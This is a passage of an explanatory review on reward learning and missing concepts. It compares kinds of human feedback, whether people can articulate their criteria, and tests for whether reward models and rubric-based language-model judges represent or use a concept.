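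The two kinds of feedback based on descriptions generally led to the best performance, though demonstrations did best with a simulated swimmer. Descriptions also remained effective when the researchers added errors to the feedback, which hurt ratings and comparisons more. However, each description was a group of similar situations and actions labelled with its average true reward, not a sentence. Unlike a person's remark, such a label can't name something that the network has no way to represent.

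The study measured the agents' returns, the learned rewards' correlation with the true reward, and their resistance to errors. It did not test whether any kind of feedback exposed a missing concept, and no people took part.

One of its results suggests that returns would be a poor test for missing concepts anyway. A simulated humanoid came close to expert performance although its learned rewards correlated weakly with the true reward, while a four-legged robot did worse than an expert although its learned rewards correlated strongly. An agent's success or failure therefore doesn't show whether its reward leaves out something that matters.

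Good performance could even lead a robot to stop asking too soon. *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, by Larian, Belsare and colleagues, describes a robot that judges for itself when it has had enough feedback. It considers all the weights that remain plausible and stops when its behaviour would almost certainly be good enough under them. In a grid world, its estimated loss fell close to zero after only about four demonstrations. With up to 40 comparisons, the loss levelled off above zero. Corrections reduced the loss faster than comparisons, even though comparisons reduced uncertainty about the weights faster.

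The robot in that study had all the features it needed. A robot missing a concept would run the same check using only weights on the features it has. If someone kept demonstrating path b for a reason those features don't capture, the robot could become confident in the wrong weights and conclude that it was ready.

In one experiment in their 2026 paper, Larian and colleagues used randomly chosen feedback to teach agents to cross grids that contained lava. Stops worked better than comparisons because they tended to come just before the agent entered the lava, whereas two randomly chosen runs rarely differed in whether they touched it. This supports the idea that the timing of an intervention indicates what matters. But the agents could already detect lava, so they only had to learn from the stops how bad it was.

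Larian and colleagues also tested a teacher that first picks the most informative environments and then the most informative feedback within them. It reduced the loss in new environments to zero or nearly zero with all four kinds of feedback. On average, it used about five environments with demonstrations and nine with stops. Varied environments should help expose missing concepts too, but this teacher chose environments by how many new conditions they placed on the weights. A pair of paths with equal known features adds no condition, so the teacher would never have picked one.

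Some experiments do start with a missing feature. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, success at feeding collapsed, but the only feedback they tested was comparisons. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* combined people's typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real robot arm. Its system learned the intended reward and kept performing well as more corrections came in, while the alternatives got worse because they accumulated irrelevant features. However, that experiment compared ways of using the same feedback, not different kinds of feedback.

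In a direct test, researchers would hide the same feature from several agents and give each a different kind of feedback from real people. They would then record how long each agent took to detect that a feature was missing, and how often agents with a complete set of features wrongly reported one missing.

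## Can people say what the agent is missing?

A robot arm that has detected that it is missing a concept still has to find out which one, and the quickest way may be to ask. Someone who pushes a cup away from their chest can usually say that it was too close. This is the main argument for verbal criticism and for having people teach the concept directly. Supporters of learning from choices and behaviour reply that people often judge well by criteria they can't state. An editor may know which of two stories is better without knowing why, and any reason they give may be a guess.

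Whether people can say what the agent is missing probably depends on the concept. Someone in a kitchen with a robot arm may be able to name the concept, as in "it's too close to me". They may recognise it without having a name for it, for example if they find one run of the arm unnerving and another fine. Or they may form the concept only when they see an example, such as the arm carrying coffee over a sleeping cat, which they had never thought to forbid.

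### Do people know what decided their choices?

Nisbett and Wilson argued in an influential paper that people are mostly unaware of what drives their choices and make up explanations afterwards. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested this view. In two studies, people made 100 choices between homes to rent, each with nine listed attributes such as size and kitchen quality. They then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers worked out the weights that best explained each person's choices and compared them with the ratings.

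The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies where people chose between homes. A group of 147 decision scientists had expected about 0.44. Around half of the people in these two studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. In a third study, where people chose between real films, the average correlation was 0.57.

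Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to guess the weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. People therefore seem to know something about how they choose that an observer can't easily infer from their choices, which is a reason to ask them.

However, these participants only had to say how much each attribute on a list had mattered to their choices, whereas someone whose robot arm lacks a concept has to come up with the attribute themselves. The participants also described their choices in their own words, but the paper doesn't analyse those descriptions.

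People did less well when choosing schools. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the correlation between an attribute's rated importance and its weight in people's choices averaged 0.39 over seven attributes. This correlation was calculated across people for each attribute, whereas Morris and colleagues calculated theirs across attributes for each person, so the two aren't directly comparable. If people had chosen using the weights they stated, 16% of their 2,828 choices would have been different.

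*Dementia Through Different Eyes* (2025) comes closer to testing whether people can name a concept. After 27 people had judged texts for signs of dementia, the researchers asked them an open question about which patterns had helped. None of them had seen the researchers' list of features. Eighteen people answered, and 65% of the cues they mentioned closely matched the list. All four features that significantly predicted the group's judgements were among those cues. But a cue counted if anyone mentioned it, so an individual may still have been wrong about their own reasons.

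### When the person can name the concept

Words should work best in this case, because they can state a rule that a learner would otherwise have to infer. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared words with demonstrations, using a version of their earlier game in which a learner collects coloured shapes and only the teacher can see which ones are worth points. Some teachers sent messages between rounds, while others replayed the round themselves as the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to give the value of all eight kinds of object.

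In the simplest version, one feature determined which shapes were good. For example, all blue shapes might be good. A harder rule was that filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good. No weighted sum of colour and fill can express this rule. If pink and filled each count as +1 and their opposites as −1, with weights w₁ for colour and w₂ for fill, filled pink shapes require w₁ + w₂ > 0 and hollow blue ones require −w₁ − w₂ > 0, which cannot both be true. An agent limited to such sums would be missing a concept, even though it could detect both colour and fill.

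Across 208 pairs of people, learners got more answers right when their teachers used words, and this advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.045). *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a similar pattern in simulated agents, in which demonstrations worked better for easy tasks and language for hard ones.

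The human learners could already see every colour, shape and fill, so the words only had to tell them how to combine these features. An arm that can't measure its distance to a person lacks one of the features it would need to combine. *Show or Tell?* (2020), which describes an earlier experiment, points out that a teacher who uses words has to guess what the learner doesn't know. Many teachers named the most valuable objects immediately but mentioned the worthless ones later or not at all.

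The feature people name also has to be relevant. In *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning*, a study of people learning to classify rocks, descriptions of features helped when those features distinguished the categories, but may have been of little use when they didn't.

People can also write criteria that help others judge a language model's answers. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people judged 100 pairs of answers. They picked the right answer 92% of the time with criteria written by people, and 61% of the time with criteria written by a language model. But people wrote their criteria for one prompt at a time, and it is harder to say in advance what will matter for every prompt.

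### When the person can recognise the concept but not name it

In a second experiment with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues hid the colours, shapes and fills from half the teachers. These teachers could still see which objects were good, but not what the good ones had in common. They were much like someone who can tell a good run of the arm from a bad one but can't say what makes it good.

Hiding the features made teaching in words much less effective, because teachers had to describe individual objects by their position on the screen. Even with simple rules, their learners scored worse than those who watched demonstrations. Hiding the features had little effect on demonstrations, because teachers could still collect the good objects. Three-quarters of all demonstrations earned the highest possible score.

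With the harder rule, teachers found demonstrations easy to give, but learners found them hard to interpret. Words were still much better when the teacher could see the features.

People can make their demonstrations more informative if they know that someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, people who were trying to teach a task visited a wider variety of coloured tiles than people who were just doing it. The teachers also revisited places an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. This strategy is harder to use when the teacher can't isolate the concept.

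Pairwise comparisons and similarity queries work better when people can't say what the agent is missing, since they only need to recognise the difference. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much written criteria leave out of people's preferences. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including fiction, mathematics and journalism, along with votes, acceptances and prizes. For each of 42 tasks, they trained one model on the full texts and another only on the texts' scores on a list of criteria and automatic checks.

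Each model's score was how often it ranked the preferred text above the other one, where 0.5 is guessing. For votes on short stories, the score was 0.607 with eight criteria and 0.665 with 144, and the estimated limit with more criteria was 0.668. The model that read the stories scored 0.79. Part of its advantage came from accidental cues, and correcting for more of them brought its score down towards 0.73. The criteria therefore achieved between 57% and 73% of that model's improvement over guessing.

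This gap affected which texts the models picked. When the two models picked different papers from a group, the full model picked the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the other model did. For accepted answers on a mathematics website, the ratio was only 1.4.

Two people then examined texts that scored high with the full model but not on the criteria. They noticed clear writing, twists and new ideas, but often found these qualities hard to describe in more detail. Like "fragile" in the kitchen, "surprising" may name the missing concept without giving the agent a way to measure it.

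These results don't prove that people can't state their criteria. Language models, not the voters, proposed the criteria. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (ρ = 0.46), so a single person might be able to explain more of their own taste. Spangher and colleagues say they haven't established that the gap consists of knowledge people can't put into words.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) compared people's own words with their choices. Twelve people described the kinds of app screens they liked, typically in about 28 words, and then chose the screen they preferred in each of eight pairs. For each new request, one system used the description to pick from 16 candidate screens, and another used the eight choices to pick from the same candidates. In comparisons among four methods, people preferred the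 choice-based picks 60.35% of the time and the description-based picks 50.9% of the time.

Much of the choice-based system's advantage may have come from information about what people in general like, because it also used judgements from 20 earlier participants. In a separate test, it predicted 61.12% of a new person's choices before that person had made any, and 62.05% after eight.

Having a word for a feature may also help people use it. Zettersten and colleagues (2023) found that adults learned categories much better, by about one standard deviation, when the features were easy to name. People may therefore apply a concept less consistently when they have no word for it, and the arm may need more of their choices to learn it.

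### When the person forms the concept on seeing examples

Asking people in advance can't reveal a concept they haven't formed yet. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem among nine people who worked with language models. They set up automatic checks on the output of a model that had to pick out names and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants could edit criteria suggested by a tool, and they graded outputs as good or bad.

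Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant, who had to decide whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call such changes "criteria drift".

Not every change involved a new concept. Two participants first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. They had relaxed a standard. The person who had to think about hashtags for the first time is a better example of forming a concept.

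Two people graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found this useful. A third wished they had done the same and suggested making everyone look at 20 examples first. The study was small, though, and the researchers supplied the task. People may have more settled criteria for work they know well.

In the 2026 study of app screens, 13 participants explained their choices on 106 pairs of screens that had divided opinion, giving 1,378 written reasons. The qualities they mentioned depended on the pair. For example, they were more likely to mention readable text when judging a reading app. Some people who said they liked minimal screens chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier.

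A reason that comes up only in context may still reflect an older preference. The 13 people kept 92.7% of their choices when they explained them, but they could see what they had chosen before. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

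For concepts like these, the agent should show people varied behaviour and let them react through comparisons, corrections or interventions. It should also let them revise earlier answers. Otherwise, someone who changes their mind halfway through may make choices that no set of weights can fit, and the agent could mistake this for a missing concept. Repeating an earlier comparison would help distinguish a change of mind from a missing concept.

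### Choosing, explaining and testing in turn

If people can name some concepts and only recognise others, an agent could alternate between showing examples and asking for explanations. It would show a person two runs, ask which is better and why, and then test the reason on new pairs. Choosing first gives the person something concrete to explain, and testing on new pairs helps catch reasons made up afterwards.

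Some evidence supports combining words and examples. The Santa Fe Institute's *Sharing visual categories through language* summarises an experiment on teaching visual categories. Words and examples worked equally well when teachers could use as much of either as they liked, but using both worked best. When teachers could use only a little material, words were more reliable. The explanation proposed in *A picture is worth 717 words* is that words are good at roughly narrowing down a category, and examples at making finer adjustments.

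The same seems to be true of criteria for language models. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), adding a few short examples to expert-written criteria increased agreement between human and model judges. Having a language model expand and reword the criteria reduced agreement.

Other researchers have built parts of the cycle. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (2025) describes a tool that infers up to six criteria from the options a person has selected and asks the person what they mean by each. It then generates eight new options that fit or challenge the criteria. The tool is meant to help people work out what they want, and isn't designed to teach an agent to measure a new concept.

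In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) test inferred reasons against further feedback. A language model reads comments in the margins of documents and writes criteria that might explain them. It uses these criteria to predict the comments, then revises the criteria where its predictions are wrong. The researchers scored the final predictions from 0 to 10 on documents the system hadn't learned from.

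| Comments on | Where the comments came from | Score without criteria | Score with learned criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | Real reviews | 3.00 | 3.42 |
| Essays | Real reviews | 7.98 | 8.71 |
| Cybersecurity documents | Created from a written rubric | 1.18 | 7.43 |

The method made a large difference in the cybersecurity task, where a written set of criteria already existed. It helped less with the real reviews of essays and research proposals. The essay scores had little room to improve. The proposal scores had plenty, but reviewers may raise concerns that are too specific to one document to turn into general criteria. In all three tasks, the system predicted what someone would say, not what they would choose.

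The test also has to involve people, because a clearer reason can still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying criteria without human labels made language-model judges agree more with each other but not with humans.

Human inconsistency limits how accurately any reason can predict a person's choices on such a test. Suppose each answer matches the person's settled preference with probability p, independently of their other answers. They will then give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.8, this equals 0.68, the figure from the three-day test. Even a perfect account of what the person wants would then predict only about 80% of their choices.

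Suppose the person in the kitchen says the cup was too close to them. The arm could show them 20 new pairs of routes that differ in the cup's distance from the person but match on every feature it already measures. The person should pick the route that keeps the cup farther away about 80% of the time if the reason is right, and about half the time if distance doesn't matter to them. If the arm accepts the reason only after at least 15 such picks, it would accept a correct reason about 80% of the time and an irrelevant one about 2% of the time.

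Another feature that varies with distance from the chair, such as distance from the edge of the table, could also pass this test, so the chair needs to be in a different place in some of the pairs. Before it can build the pairs, the arm also needs a provisional way to measure distance from the chair, such as a program written by a language model. If the answers then look random, the program may be wrong rather than the reason.

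The agent also has to ask useful questions. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tests how well language models draw out requirements that a client hasn't stated. The models uncovered a moderate share of the requirements about content and interaction, but almost always less than 1% of those about visual style. So when a person doesn't mention style, it may only be because the agent didn't ask.

Even a reason that passes the test may not fully explain a person's choices. Spangher and colleagues found that putting more emphasis on stated criteria made their models lose more of the preferences that the criteria didn't capture. An agent should therefore keep learning from the person's choices after it has accepted a reason for them.

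None of these studies has a person go through the whole cycle with an agent that lacks a concept, then tests whether the agent can use that concept in a new setting. The feature-teaching experiments don't cover the whole cycle either, because the researchers told people which feature to teach.

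## Do pretrained models lack the concept or fail to use it?

In most of the robot studies, the agent had a short list of features, and researchers knew which concept was missing because they had left it out. A large pretrained model may already represent almost any concept a person can put into words, yet ignore that concept when judging an answer. In that case, feedback only has to get the model to use the concept, not teach it.

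Suppose a language model summarises a story in which a woman sells her late father's boat to pay her brother's debts. The summary mentions the sale but not the reason. A reader thinks the summary misses the point, but a reward model gives it a high score.

As Nadaf (2026) explains in *reward-lens*, many reward models calculate their score with the formula

r = w·h + b

Here h is a list of activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads, and b is a constant. The formula is almost the same as the robot arm's R = w·Φ, but the network has learned its own features and nobody has labelled them.

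The made-up scores below are for a polished summary that leaves out the motive and a plainer one that includes it. Motive counts as 1 if the summary gives it and 0 otherwise.

| State of the concept | Reward | Polished, no motive | Plainer, with motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not represented | polish | 5 | 4 |
| Represented but unused | polish + 0 × motive | 5 | 4 |
| Used with the wrong weight | polish + 0.5 × motive | 5 | 4.5 |
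| Used as the reader wants | polish + 3 × motive | 5 | 7 |

The model picks the wrong summary in every row except the last, so its choice doesn't reveal what is wrong.

By the definition used for the robot arm, an unused concept isn't missing, because changing its weight from 0 to 3 solves the problem. But many systems score answers with a rubric, a written list of criteria. If no criterion mentions motives, the rubric is missing that concept and no weighting of its criteria will reward it, even if the model that wrote the rubric can recognise a motive.

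### Three tests for the missing motive

An engineer can look for the concept with a probe, a simple classifier that detects it from the model's activations. For the boat story, the engineer would collect summaries of many stories, some that include the main character's motive and some that omit it, and train the probe to tell them apart. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain information about motives. The two kinds of summary should be similar in length, or the probe may learn to detect length instead.

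A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that a simple probe may miss information that is present but hard to extract. The model's own output can also mislead. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes probes that could identify the hidden concept each language model had been fine-tuned around, even when the model was writing about something else.

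The second test is to ask the model to apply the concept, by judging whether a summary explains why the woman sells the boat and by writing a summary that does. The engineer should repeat this with new stories, because a correct definition of "motive" isn't enough. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but could then fail to classify examples or write their own.

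A reward model that only produces scores can't answer such questions. The engineer could question the language model it was built from, but training on preferences may have changed what the reward model represents.

The third test is to add the motive to the summary, change nothing else, and see whether the score moves. This is difficult because language models tend to make other changes when they rewrite a text. For example, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote a review to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos. In *RATE*, they solve this problem by rewriting twice, and they tested the method on these reviews.

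| Version of one review | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. For the boat story, the engineer would have a model add the motive, then remove it, and compare the two rewrites.

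The method assumes that a rewrite causes the same unwanted changes whether it adds or removes a motive. But adding a motive may lengthen a summary and removing it may shorten it, so the engineer should ask for versions of equal length.

If adding the motive changes the score, the engineer still has to check whether the change is large enough. Suppose people prefer the version with the motive 80% of the time. In the noisily rational model with β = 1, this corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. If adding the motive raises the score by only 0.5, the reward model predicts that people will prefer that version 62% of the time, so it gives motives too little weight.

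Together, the tests should produce these results:

| State of the concept | Probe on new stories | Applying it when asked | Score when only the motive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not represented | Close to guessing | Fails | No consistent change |
| Represented but unused | Works | Succeeds | No consistent change |
| Used with the wrong weight | Works | Succeeds | Moves by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction |

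### Results from inside the models

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to read six qualities of an answer from models' activations. The harmlessness probe used about 12,000 labelled answers. It was right 78.1% of the time on a chat model with 13 billion parameters, but only 54.5% of the time on UltraRM-13B, a reward model of the same size. It also scored exactly 54.5% on a much smaller reward model, so on both reward models it may have given every answer the same label.

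Harmlessness was much easier to read in other reward models, with a best score of 90.9%. An engineer therefore can't assume that a reward model represents every concept that a chat model does. These results don't show whether preference training removed the concept from UltraRM or the concept was already hard to read before that training.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the concept. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They then ranked the features by how strongly the probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

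They then removed features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 23 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 10.5% of answers on average. Removing 23 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 5.9%, and removing random ones changed 1.0%. Much of what the probe read therefore had little effect on the answers.

Nadaf's experiments show that changes in a reward model's score are hard to interpret. For each of several concepts, Nadaf found a direction in the activations that separated texts with more of the concept from texts with less, then pushed the activations along it. In the reward model Skywork, each step towards "confidence" raised the score by 0.77, and each step towards "hedging" raised it by 0.71. These concepts are close to opposites, so the directions probably captured something other than the concepts they were named after.

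Changing the text gave a different result. Skywork scored confident versions lower than less confident ones, though Nadaf tested only two pairs. An engineer who relied on only one of these tests could be wrong about whether Skywork rewards confidence.

Reward models use different scales, so the raw sizes of their score changes aren't directly comparable. A step towards "helpfulness" raised the score by 0.85 in Skywork but only 0.008 in another reward model, ArmoRM, which uses a much smaller scale. On pairs that tested helpfulness, the typical difference between the two answers' scores was 6.4 for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. The step's effect was therefore about 13% of the typical difference in Skywork and about 10% in ArmoRM, so the small raw change doesn't show that ArmoRM is insensitive to helpfulness.

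Reber and colleagues found that simpler comparisons can exaggerate a concept's effect. When they compared the average scores that several leading reward models gave to longer and shorter answers, length seemed to have a much larger effect than it did with double rewriting. An engineer who trusted the simpler comparison might change a weight that was mostly right.

If the tests show that a reward model ignores a concept, similar rewrites can help fix the problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method in which a language model makes an answer worse in one important respect while changing as little else as possible. The reward model then trains on pairs of original and worsened answers. For the boat story, a pair would be a good summary and the same summary without the motive.

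### Criteria that models can apply but leave out

The strongest evidence that models fail to use concepts they have comes from *RubricBench*, which has 1,147 misleading pairs of answers. People wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Language models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with their own rubric, or with the human one.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
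|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judges did much better with human criteria than with their own, so they could apply many concepts that they had left out of their rubrics. The difference was largest for safety, where Gemini-3-Flash was right 25.3% of the time with its own criteria and 91.3% with human ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

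One user asked how much 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required asking for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. A model that can do this calculation presumably has the concept of an interest rate, but its rubric didn't include a check for whether the user had given one. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a factual error goes unnoticed because an essential criterion is missing.

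Five systems for generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched none of the human ones. Sampling more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two human criteria per prompt.

These figures probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because *RubricBench* selects difficult and misleading pairs. Models have also improved since its release in March 2026. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, also concludes from the benchmark that the models had enough capacity but focused on the wrong things. The survey reports that different models write very different rubrics, so asking a second model might reveal some of what the first left out.

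Even with human rubrics, the best judges were wrong about 15% of the time, and some of these errors involved giving a requirement the wrong weight. One prompt required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge found that neither answer met the NFL requirement, but it counted this essential requirement as just one of five items and chose the answer that satisfied more of them.

### How well language models choose features for robots

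In *Masked IRL*, the language model GPT-4o marks which of the arm's 19 measurements are relevant. The measurements include the positions of the arm's hand, a laptop and a person.

| Instruction | Relevant measurements it marked | Marked measurements that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, such as "Stay away from the laptop" | 100% | 79% |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 91% | 53% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 88% | 71% |

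To clarify an instruction, GPT-5 compared the person's demonstration with the shortest path. If the person said "Stay away" and curved around the laptop, they probably meant to stay away from the laptop. GPT-5's suggestions included the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. With clarified instructions, GPT-4o marked far fewer irrelevant measurements but missed slightly more of the relevant ones.

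If the arm deleted every unmarked measurement, it could never recover from such a miss. *Masked IRL* instead randomly varies an unmarked measurement during training and penalises the reward model if its score changes. The measurement stays available, so the demonstrations can still show that it matters. With GPT-4o's imperfect marks, this method worked better than deletion.

The language model only filters a list, as in Merker and colleagues' question-asking arm. If the person says "Stay away from the cat", GPT-4o can't mark the cat's position if the arm doesn't measure it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to work out which reward features a remark is about. Combining remarks with physical corrections reduced errors in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with simpler methods, including one that used only corrections.

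The system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* can add features to its list of features. When a feature was missing, the system scored a perfect 1.00 by questioning GPT-4o step by step. GPT-4o scored only 0.64 when asked to rewrite the whole feature set in a single step. Since the same model did well with more structured questions, its poor result probably didn't come from lacking the concept.

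### When to explain and when to show

If the model already has the concept, verbal feedback has a clear advantage over pairwise comparisons. The reader can say "Explain why she sells the boat", and an engineer can add "Does the summary explain the main character's motive?" to the rubric. With pairwise comparisons, the engineer would first have to rule out length and polish as reasons for the reader's preferences, though comparisons remain useful for deciding how much the motive should count.

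A request to "keep the cup away from the good glasses" is harder. A language model can represent glasses and their value, but its training data doesn't show which ones this household considers good. Describing them, for example as "the ones with blue rims", might be enough. If the good glasses look like all the others and matter only because they belonged to a grandparent, the person has to point them out.

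Specialised fields also have local concepts. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models writing rubrics for medical questions captured some of the general intent of expert rubrics but missed detailed clinical criteria. Giving a model expert rubrics for similar questions made its own rubrics more like the experts'. The examples may help by prompting the model to use concepts it can already represent, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model lacked them.

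A person may also care about something that no short description captures, such as a particular kind of dry humour in a summary. They could label examples, and an engineer could train a probe to recognise it from the model's activations. The probe's output could then become a new feature, much like that of a network trained on feature traces. Huo and colleagues used about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers for each probe, which is far more than one person would want to provide. Some concepts may need many fewer.

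An engineer can test whether a model needs examples by explaining the concept to it and asking it to judge new cases. If its judgements match the person's, the explanation was enough. If they don't, the engineer can add examples and test again, though examples can't make up for a measurement missing from the input.
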